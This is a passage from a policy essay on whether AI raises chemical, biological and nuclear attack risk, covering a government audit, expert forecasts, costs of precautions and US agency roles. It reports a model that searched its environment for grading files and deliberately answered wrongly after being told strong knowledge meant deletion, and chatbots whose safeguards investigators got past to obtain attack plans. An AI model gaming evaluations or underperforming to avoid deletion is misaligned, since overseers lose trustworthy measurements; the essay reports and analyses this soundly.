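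Some of the information was also wrong. One chatbot suggested a date when no event was taking place, and others gave inaccurate maps or overlooked walls that would have blocked an attacker. These errors make the plans less impressive but not useless, because an attacker who visited the site would notice most of them, as the investigators did.

The audit is better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few tests for statistical significance or for comparing the companies, but four tests can show that a problem exists. If safeguards withstood 12 hours of determined effort nine times out of ten, and the tests were independent, they would fail all four tests in only one of every 10,000 such audits. An earlier GAO note had concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse.

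Kevin Walsh, who directs the office's IT and cybersecurity audits, said the results were evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies" operating them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The companies replied that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers, though the audit did not verify that result.

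The audit is difficult to apply to CBRN weapons. Developers give special attention to biological and chemical requests, so their safeguards on those subjects may be stronger than the ones the investigators met. Planning is also a larger part of the work in a conventional bombing than in a biological attack, which requires laboratory skill that no plan supplies. Walsh told Cybernews that AI cannot go to the shop for an attacker, though he expects agents to do more of the work in future (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

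### Why people distrust the assessments

Developers largely assess their own models. They choose the threshold, the tests and the comparison models, and decide what the results mean. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no model report met a common set of reporting standards for chemical and biological tests. Even an outside scoring system can leave a company some discretion. Nemesys Insights, for example, lets clients adjust the weight they give to different parts of a plan. Adjusting the weights could hardly have changed the conclusion of Reflection's trial, since most participants scored zero, but it could matter when results are close.

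The larger AI companies have let some outside testers examine much more than a finished chatbot. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute safeguard prototypes, internal guidance and models with the safeguards removed, for tests aimed at preventing biological misuse. Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to its models and to the system it uses to find weaknesses in its safeguards.

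A company or a government can withdraw outside testers' access to a model. The British institute wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. Britain's AI minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The objection that developers grade their own models is weaker only where outsiders have full access.

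#### Secret results

Outsiders often cannot check the most important findings. The GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan. Reflection's specialists left several key items out of their scoring system so that it would not guide an attacker. Governments classify their own evidence on nuclear and state weapons programmes.

There are good reasons for this secrecy, but they do not apply to everything that developers and governments withhold. A developer would not help anyone build a weapon by publishing its definition of a novice, the number of participants, the baseline and the result that would count as material uplift. Gupta and colleagues recommend fixing such criteria before a study begins, which would make it harder for a company to interpret the results in its own favour afterwards. Reviewers with security clearances could examine the rest. The public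 would still have to trust those reviewers, but would no longer depend only on the company.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects signs of a test may refuse more often than it would with a real user, or perform worse than it can, which would make it look safer than it is.

Reflection's results provide some evidence for this concern. During the DNA exercises, Beam searched its working environment for files that might reveal how it would be graded, though it found nothing useful. In a separate test, Reflection told the model that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion. Beam then gave deliberately wrong answers often enough for the company to study the behaviour. The test was artificial, but it shows that a model can lower its own score when given a reason to.

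Testers can look for this behaviour. A second model monitoring Beam detected its deliberate mistakes with high accuracy. Reflection also counted how often Beam's output mentioned being in a test, and found similar rates in most of its safety tests and in ordinary conversations. The company accepts that a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Covert work like the GAO's reduces this problem because the requests come through ordinary accounts, but investigators see only the public product, whereas a laboratory can test a model's full ability without safeguards.

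#### Commercial motives

A developer that warns its model could help make weapons is also advertising how powerful the model is. The warning may encourage governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. People who suspect developers of these motives are right to want evidence beyond a chief executive's word.

A company can also profit from a reassuring assessment. Reflection's business is to release open-weight models, and a finding that Beam materially raised the risk would have been a strong reason not to release it. If commercial interest were enough to discredit alarming assessments, it would discredit reassuring ones as well. How a company reached its result and what it did afterwards are more useful evidence. A "High" rating is more than publicity, because it commits a developer to safeguards that cost money and may annoy legitimate scientists. In November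 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. Such a delay is better evidence of real concern than a speech, although sincere executives can still misjudge the risk.

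## Acting on a small probability and uncertain evidence

The experiments and model tests do not settle how much AI raises the risk of a CBRN attack, and a firm answer may take years. The fourth premise in the argument for government action is that the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime. Two arguments support this premise, and they require different evidence. Under the expected-loss argument, a precaution is justified if it costs less than the loss it would prevent on average, so a government must estimate the probability of an attack. Under the precautionary argument, some disasters are so bad that a credible possibility is enough to justify precautions.

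### The expected-loss argument

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A precaution is worth paying for if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. This can be true even if an attack is unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI adds an average of one attack a century and that each attack costs $1 trillion in deaths, illness and economic damage. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year, and a measure that removes a tenth of it is worth $1 billion a year. If the added risk is 100 times smaller, the same measure is worth only $10 million a year.

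| Attacks that AI adds each year (invented) | Expected loss a year | Value of removing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.001 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 0.0001 | $100 million | $10 million |

A measure that costs $100 million a year is well worth the money in the top row, breaks even in the middle row and is a waste of money in the bottom row. The cost of an attack and the share of risk removed are also uncertain, but the public argument is mostly about the probability in the left-hand column. Sceptics generally accept that a man-made epidemic would be terrible, but doubt that AI makes one much more likely.

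Much of that doubt concerns how many people would try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who fears that if many malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism. According to the article, those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make and use a biological weapon.

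Advocates can exploit this calculation, because a sufficiently frightening scenario can make up for almost any reduction in probability. If they describe an attack that would cost $100 trillion, the measure in the bottom row is worth $1 billion again. An honest estimate has to take into account that the worst attacks are also likely to be the hardest to carry out.

### The precautionary argument

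Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could add to the danger from biological weapons. Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026) reports his warning but gives no probability. The precautionary argument does not require one, because it holds that incomplete evidence does not justify inaction when the harm would be grave and irreversible.

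Brookings (2020) calls this way of thinking "possibilistic". Analysts who can't calculate the odds imagine a wide range of outcomes and focus on how bad each would be. This approach is appealing because official investigators blamed a "failure of imagination" for the surprise of the September 11 attacks. It also avoids false precision about events that have rarely happened.

However, the argument does not establish how much a government should spend. It applies equally to every imaginable disaster, and governments cannot guard against all of them. It can even be used against a precaution, because a rule that slows research might delay the vaccine that would have stopped the next pandemic. Officials still need at least a rough idea of how probable each disaster is to decide which ones deserve attention.

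The precautionary argument is most convincing as a modest rule that governments should not delay cheap, reversible measures because the evidence is incomplete. That rule would cover screening DNA orders, which Biden required before DHS had finished its evaluation. The argument gives much less support to measures that are expensive or hard to undo.

### How experts estimate the probability

There have been too few successful attacks to calculate their probability from past cases, so researchers ask people to estimate it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match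 a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

That increase of 1.2 percentage points is close to the 0.01 a year in the invented example. If the median specialist were right, a measure costing several hundred million dollars a year could easily be worthwhile.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, though most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Despite this result, a later survey suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5%.

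In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked about Hong's laboratory trial and the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, although o3's result was public by then. The two surveys asked different people, so the comparison is rough, but success on a written test seems to have alarmed forecasters less than the specialists in the first survey had predicted.

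The forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. The upper figure is 200 times the lower one, a bigger gap than between the top and bottom rows of the invented example. If the loss were $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $50 million a year at the lower probability and $10 billion at the upper. Both figures include laboratory accidents and attacks in which AI plays no part, so the risk that AI adds is smaller.

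Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Virologists made the least accurate predictions about the trial. Their median forecast was that 40% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The superforecasters predicted 16%, also too high but much closer. Experts in a subject are apparently poor at predicting what beginners can do in it, so there is reason for caution when a virologist says that AI has made the work easy.

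#### A worked estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk only from individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Its model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, and other factors, ending with the number of deaths.

Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus and helped attackers produce satisfactory plans. Under these assumptions, the chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. This would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti valued at roughly $100 billion, or a little over $8 million a life.

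The ranges around these figures are very wide. Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% without the advance in AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The bottom of the second range equals the central estimate without the advance. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central figures, equivalent to about 6,000 more expected deaths a year.

These forecasts also concern a capability that nobody has demonstrated. Hong's trial tested novices on a harmless core sequence of tasks and did not find that AI helped them complete it.

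| Source | Event, chance per year | Without the assumed advance | With it | The assumed advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median specialist | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | AI helps graduates make a virus and plan an attack |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | The same |
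| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | A new trial finds a fivefold gain for novices |

#### How far to trust the forecasts

Some published numbers are far higher. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that a survey of 272 experts put the chance of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 21%. The figure stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the figure is of little use for judging CBRN risk, because the survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and a cyberattack alone might cause such a loss.

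Another expert panel gave only a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Anyone who quotes an expert forecast should state which event it covers.

Past forecasts of such attacks also give little reason for confidence. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years. Crude chemical bombs in Iraq arguably counted as such an attack, but no terrorist killed large numbers of people with a CBRN weapon in those years. The reasoning behind forecasts can also be hard to inspect. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, the organisers collected estimates of catastrophic risk from pathogens without written explanations, for fear that they might contain dangerous ideas (*What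 do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

Forecasts like these suggest that a few tenths of a percent a year is a reasonable working figure for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak, and that AI could add anything from a negligible amount to several times the existing risk. They are too rough to support a precise budget.

### "Possible is not plausible"

April Arnold and Al Mauroni object to basing any policy on nightmare scenarios. "Just because a scenario is possible does not mean it is plausible," they write. Both have worked for many years on defence against chemical and biological weapons or on the treaties that ban them, so they are not dismissing the weapons themselves.

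They think that American policy went wrong after 2001 because people from neighbouring fields filled the debate with untested scenarios and drowned out the specialists. Since then, the government has lost several possible means of checking such claims. Congress ended an annual report on efforts to counter these weapons in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on the subject in 2019, and a series of conferences for policy and technical staff ended after 2023. In 2024 the government also stopped funding a University of Maryland database of attempts by non-state groups to get or use CBRN weapons.

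This objection is powerful against the precautionary argument, under which the possibility of an attack is almost enough reason to act. It is weaker against the expected-loss argument, because Arnold and Mauroni never say how probable an attack must be to count as plausible. A risk of 0.2% a year amounts to about 2% over a decade. Most people would find a 2% chance of a plane crash intolerable, though they would consider the same chance of rain negligible.

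Some people want officials to rely more on data from real incidents. Better records would show who tries to get weapons of mass destruction and where they fail, and there seems to be no good reason to let the database of these incidents lapse. But records of people who had no capable AI can't show how much AI would have helped them.

#### The Iraq precedent

In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), Peter Bergen blames the 2003 American invasion of Iraq on defectors' false claims and policymakers' faulty assumptions. The case for war relied on the precautionary argument that waiting for proof would be reckless because the harm could be so great.

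The invasion of Iraq is a warning against taking drastic, irreversible action on evidence that outsiders cannot check. A rule requiring DNA suppliers to verify their customers is far less drastic, and the government can repeal it if it proves unnecessary. Iraq is a closer comparison for a secret finding that forces a developer to withdraw a model, because the public would again have to take the evidence on trust.

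False alarms also do damage later. Arnold and Mauroni argue that when no weapons turned up in Iraq, American policymakers dropped the whole subject and gave little attention to the programmes of Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran. If officials exaggerate the danger from AI now, people may be less willing to listen to them when better evidence arrives.

### What precautions cost

#### Beneficial science

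The same knowledge is often useful for both medicine and weapons. Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026) notes that Anthropic cut off the foreign scientists it described in September 2026, although it accepted that their motives might not have been sinister. Research like theirs can help scientists develop vaccines and drugs. Steph Guerra, a biologist who formerly helped the US government test AI models for security risks, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she hopes AI will speed up the search for cures for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

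The cost of a safeguard depends largely on how many legitimate users it blocks. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a filter removes a tenth of the risk AI adds but wrongly blocks 1% of a million legitimate biologists, each of whom loses $10,000 of work a year. The filter then costs science $100 million a year. That is a tenth of the value of the harm it prevents if AI adds 0.01 attacks a year, but ten times that value if AI adds 0.0001. Blocking a project that would have led to an important medicine would cost far more than $10,000, but nobody would know which project that was.

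#### Likelier threats

Money and staff used to counter AI-enabled bioweapons are not available for other dangers, which matters more when a government is cutting its experts. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals who think that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads. For almost any purpose, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable, and AI also makes several of these easier. On this view, AI has not yet given attackers much reason to change their choice of weapon.

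The point is weaker for people who want indiscriminate slaughter, such as members of an apocalyptic cult. Olvera also accepts that new technology, including laboratory robots, could change the balance. Still, most attackers will probably keep using ordinary weapons, and budgets should reflect that.

How far it should do so again depends on the probability. If Righetti's central estimate is right, removing a tenth of the added risk would save an average of 1,200 lives a year. If the added risk is 100 times smaller, removing a tenth of it would save 12. If the same money spent on police work against bombings would save 100 lives a year, the police work would be a poor choice in the first case and a much better one in the second.

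### Why not wait for better evidence?

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build several layers of defence before an attack with a weapon of mass destruction shows that AI can help someone make one. She is right that the most convincing evidence would come too late. But laboratory trials can provide earlier warnings, so a government does not have to choose between acting now and waiting for a disaster. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how such a warning would change their estimates of the risk. The median would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of Hong's trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

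Another reason not to wait is that AI is advancing quickly. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the language models available then did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond that from internet access alone, and that nobody had a detailed account of how better information would lead to real harm. Both conclusions were reasonable at the time, but within four months a new AI model had matched leading virologists on the troubleshooting test, and within a year Righetti had published a model of how such help might lead to deaths. The UK AI Security Institute also found that AI-written laboratory procedures in virology and bacteriology became markedly more feasible between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV Profit.

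However, experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to take at least five years longer than it did to pass the virology test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. Rapid progress is therefore a good reason to start early on measures that take years to set up, but it is weaker evidence that the danger has grown at the same pace.

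Some precautions would be useful even if no terrorist ever used AI. In 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American officials, called for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. All three would help against natural outbreaks. If a programme costs $1 billion a year and saves $900 million by reducing the harm from natural disease, it has to save only $100 million by reducing the harm from AI-enabled attacks. It therefore breaks even in the middle row of the invented example instead of the top one. This reasoning does not apply to chatbot filters, and it does little to justify precautions against nuclear or radiological weapons.

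### Measures each side could accept

People who think the added risk is tiny could still support a measure that costs little or has other benefits. Disease surveillance is the clearest example. Screening DNA orders is another, because it would also catch a dangerous customer who had never used AI. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on synthetic DNA, according to an account of a *New York Times* analysis on the Greek site enikos.gr. The same account quotes Drew Endy, a Stanford University synthetic biologist who has written on biosecurity, as saying that today's chatbots have had a "relatively limited" effect on the risk. Someone who agrees with Endy about chatbots could still support the controls.

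Both sides should also want better evidence. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that AI companies help fund the Maryland database, and that Anthropic add specialists in biology or biological weapons to its national security advisory council. More laboratory trials would also help. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the expected loss is $4 billion a year higher at an annual risk of 0.7% than at 0.3%, so a trial that let a government determine which figure to use would probably repay its cost many times over.

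People who put the added risk near 1% a year would go much further. The specialists in the 2025 survey thought the risk would reach 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make a dangerous virus, and that a package of measures could bring it back down to 0.4%. The package included mandatory DNA screening, which sceptics could accept. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, it also required frontier models to be closed, which would end the release of new open-weight models at the frontier. Sceptics are unlikely to agree to that on present evidence, because it would place a large burden on legitimate users and sceptics think the benefit would be very small.

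They might agree to restrictions that take effect only if a trial finds a large gain for novices. But for an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before release.

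## Why security agencies, and whether they have the capacity

Even if a precaution is worth taking, it may not be a job for a security agency. The fifth premise in the argument for government action is that these agencies have something AI developers lack. There are five main reasons to think so, but some of them support civilian regulation just as well.

### What an agency could add

Most victims of a CBRN attack would have had no dealings with the company whose model helped the attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model earns a company $200 million and adds $500 million to the expected loss from attacks. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the company only $50 million, it profits from a release that leaves society worse off. That is a good reason for a government to intervene, though not necessarily through a security agency. Pollution and unsafe medicines raise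 the same problem, and governments leave them to civilian regulators, as the European Union has largely done with AI.

A civilian regulator would find the agencies' secret knowledge harder to replace. Governments classify the design of nuclear weapons and some research on biological ones, so a company cannot lawfully collect everything it would need to judge a model's answers. Anthropic accepts that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes it hard for a private company to assess the risk alone. However, this reason for involving the agencies is strongest for nuclear weapons, where AI probably matters least, because a terrorist group with excellent advice would still have no fissile material. In biology, where advice may matter more, scientists publish most of what they know and companies can hire them. The agencies' biological secrets mostly concern old weapons programmes and the activities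 of hostile states.

Police and intelligence agencies also know about actual plots. A company that notices a strange question about toxins usually cannot find out whether the user belongs to a violent group or has been buying equipment, but the FBI sometimes can. The company, though, normally has the first evidence that somebody has misused its chatbot. OpenAI did not report the people who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons, so the FBI could not compare their names with its own records. This is a good reason for companies and agencies to share information with each other, which they can do without the FBI testing models.

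Only governments can search cargo, arrest suspects, control radioactive sources or run an emergency response. These powers matter most when an attacker is acquiring materials or delivering a weapon, the stages where AI seems to help least. They also work whether or not an AI model advised the attacker, and a border officer can use a radiation detector without knowing anything about AI. The powers are therefore a stronger reason to fund DHS's ordinary work against weapons of mass destruction than to involve the department in judging models.

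A public body can compare unreleased models from different developers. If the companies shared their records, it could also notice one person splitting questions among several chatbots. But CAISI, a civilian body, already tests several companies' models, so a security agency is needed to compare models only when the tests use secret information.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of that, and they are also where an agency and a developer have worked together most closely.

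### Nuclear testing by the Department of Energy

The National Nuclear Security Administration is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, to see whether people could use it for dangerous nuclear work. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Later that year the White House told the department to develop rapid, systematic tests of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified information where necessary.

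Anthropic and the NNSA then built a tool to detect misuse. Anthropic describes the work in four steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed the company to see it.
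3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically, much as a spam filter labels email.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial conversations from the NNSA's examples and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

The NNSA could not hand over its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its customers' data. Any such partnership will face a similar problem. The artificial conversations let the NNSA and Anthropic check each other's work without sharing confidential information.

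In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. The headline claim of 96% in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) comes from this figure.

These three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. Among real users the proportion must be tiny, so false alarms are a much bigger problem in real use than in the test. Suppose a million people have harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 have harmful ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100, but if it wrongly flagged even 1% of the harmless conversations, staff would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms. The test was too small to rule out a 1% false alarm rate. If about 100 of its conversations were harmless, a classifier with that rate would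 have a 37% chance of flagging none of them.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic staff who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying requests and did not know the classifier was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's account includes no case of a real user seeking a weapon. It also does not report how much Claude could help such a person, which was the question that began the project.

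The project is still the best evidence for the fifth premise. The NNSA supplied knowledge that Anthropic could not have obtained lawfully, and Anthropic supplied software and information about real conversations that the NNSA did not have. Anthropic also promised to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. A biological version would probably be harder to build, because a question from a vaccine laboratory can be identical to one from a weapons programme.

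#### Whether the department can keep up

The Department of Energy has since gained access to more models. NNSA reports that Los Alamos runs frontier models on its Venado supercomputer and was among the first federal laboratories to build relationships with OpenAI and Nvidia, the chip company. OpenAI has signed a memorandum with the department to share information and coordinate work. Both arrangements are mainly about using AI for science. Laboratory staff who use a model every day will learn a lot about it, but they or someone else must still test it for misuse.

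In June 2026 the NNSA opened a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, for secret information about nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). It was the first cloud system with agency-wide approval for this type of data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency's weapons modelling had made it a leading customer for the world's fastest computers for 30 years, but its head, Brandon Williams, said at the opening that on AI the government "can no longer set the pace". He said it could not keep up if it went on taking five to seven years to buy technology.

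Williams was talking about computing in general, but tests that use classified data need classified computers, and developers release new models every few months. During the year of red-teaming that preceded the classifier, Anthropic replaced the model that was first tested. If the agency with the best claim to the job has difficulty keeping up, the others probably will too.

### How the agencies compare

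Another candidate is the Department of Health and Human Services, which helps regulate who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and pays for much of the country's medical research. The order of June 2, 2026 gave the NSA the main role in judging models' hacking abilities, and American intelligence agencies have also tested Anthropic's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

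| Body | Relevant expertise | Legal power | Access to models | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | Detection, disease monitoring and emergencies, now spread over several offices | Strong at borders and in transport; none to withhold a model | Little of its own, except for its cybersecurity agency's role in the June order | Medium; it published its 2024 report |
| Department of Energy | Unmatched on nuclear weapons | Controls nuclear secrets; cannot make a developer submit a model | Good, through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Low on test results |
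| CAISI | Testing AI models; needs other agencies for weapons knowledge | None over developers | Broadest in the US government, but voluntary | Medium |
| NSA | Codes, computer security and foreign intelligence; little biology | Decides which models count as "covered" under the June order, but cannot block a release | Voluntary | Very low |
| FBI | Plots, suspects and evidence | Strong; can investigate, search and arrest | No regular testing role; depends on companies' reports or legal orders for records | Low until a case reaches court |
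| Health department | Diseases, laboratory safety and medical research | Some, over dangerous pathogens and the research it funds | No known regular access | Fairly high |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing AI models and their safeguards | None; it is a research body | Broad but voluntary, and uncertain for a time in 2026 | Fairly high |

The bodies with the strongest legal powers have the least access to AI models, while those with the best access rely on developers to grant it voluntarily. The health department and the universities know most about biological weapons, which worry officials most, but the White House has built its newest testing arrangements around the NSA, whose main expertise is in other fields.

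A sensible arrangement would have a civilian body run the tests and ask other agencies for what it lacks, such as the NNSA's nuclear secrets or the health department's knowledge of disease. CAISI's instructions are already broadly in line with this, but its small budget pays for only a few staff to coordinate several much larger departments. The remaining task is to connect what a model can do with the ways people actually get weapons. Until 2026, the United States had an office in DHS that seemed suited to this task.

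### The rise and break-up of the CWMD Office

The CWMD Office was created in 2018, during President Trump's first term. It was meant to bring together responsibility for these weapons, which had been scattered around DHS. Its break-up has scattered that responsibility again. The office's legal authorization lapsed in 2023. The House had voted unanimously that year to renew it, but the renewal did not become law, and the office continued with money from annual spending bills. Its future was therefore insecure when it wrote its report on AI in 2024.

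In its budget for fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed closing the office and distributing its work. Spending laws normally forbid DHS to reorganise itself without permission from Congress. Congress had allowed a smaller transfer of the office's functions in fiscal 2022, and in 2026 it accepted the whole proposal. Section 513 of the DHS spending law exempted the break-up from the usual restriction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The law took effect on April 30, 2026, seven months into the fiscal year.

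Congress uses an explanatory statement to tell a department how to spend its money. The statement for the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* divides about $375 million as follows.

| New home within DHS | What it received | Funding for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Training and exercises, biological support, operational support, and Securing the Cities, a programme for large urban areas | $216.7 million |
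| Secretary's office | Assessment of CBRN risks, planning of detection systems, and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $57.2 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, development and technical forensics | $54.4 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors for ports and railways, and smaller detectors | $42.1 million |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard and Secret Service | Portable detectors | $4.6 million |

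Congress also ordered the Secretary to appoint a senior civil servant as the department's lead coordinator for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. The Secretary had to brief Congress within 90 days on plans to ensure "no degradation" of the office's former functions, so Congress evidently saw a risk that the work would suffer.

#### The case for the break-up

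The office spent much of its money on equipment and services that other parts of DHS used. Customs officers operate the radiation monitors at ports, so their agency can reasonably buy and maintain them. FEMA already runs much of the department's training. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical security, thinks it makes sense to transfer the monitors to the customs agency and the office's training to FEMA. The agencies that use portable detectors may also choose them better than a central office would.

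The break-up also cut much less than the word suggests, because Congress kept funding detection, training, research and disease monitoring. Putting a programme's staff under new management does not by itself make the programme worse.

#### Callahan's case against it

Callahan, who led the office from 2023 to 2025, argued before the break-up that closing it would be a grave mistake. In *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, she wrote that closing it would save little, since it cost less than 1% of the DHS budget, and would make a successful attack more likely. She added that no single state could afford to prepare for a rare biological or radiological attack, and that the country was about to host the football World Cup and the Olympics.

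Her best examples are about relationships. In Seattle, local officials told her that the committees for BioWatch, the air-monitoring programme, were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly. She credits that group with first detecting COVID-19 in the United States, although BioWatch was not designed to find it. At the Indianapolis 500 motor race, the office arranged help from trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida.

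Callahan had run the office, so her favourable view of it is unsurprising. Her examples show that somebody should bring these people together, but in principle FEMA could do that. The examples also have little to do with AI, which she mentions only as something that could "eventually" lower the barriers to a weapon. But such networks take years to form and are easily lost when their organisers move, and a comparison of budgets would not show that loss.

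Coyle raises a different objection, that a coordinator in the civil service will have much less influence than the assistant secretary who led the CWMD Office. When the heads of FEMA and Customs and Border Protection want to spend the money on something more urgent, the coordinator may be able to do little except complain.

The administration's own plans also weaken the case for scattering the work. Its fiscal 2027 budget request proposes a new office inside CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, this office would take over the CWMD Office's strategy, risk assessment, intelligence analysis, disease monitoring, grants and research. Only the purchase of detection equipment would stay with the agencies that use it. If Congress agrees, most of the CWMD Office will have been broken up and reassembled within about a year,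 and some experienced staff will probably leave during that time.

#### Staff losses

Several of the agencies that took over the work are short of staff. FEMA received well over half of the money, and at the end of March 2026 it had fewer staff than at any time since 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2027 budget request would give it the fewest permanent positions in a decade. Congress rejected FEMA's fiscal 2025 job cuts in its explanatory statement.

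The same statement gives a reason to worry about how FEMA handles grants, which now include Securing the Cities. FEMA held back its fiscal 2025 preparedness grants until the last week of the year, and nearly four months later states and cities still could not access the money. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee text, FEMA disregarded a legal deadline.

The research side had lost capacity too. DHS had ended its partnerships with some university research centres, and Congress gave the Science and Technology Directorate 30 days to restore those whose agreements had not expired. The 2027 budget request would cut 215 positions at headquarters, most of them already vacant. These figures cover whole agencies, so they do not show how many specialists in chemical or biological weapons have left.

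#### Who now has the AI work

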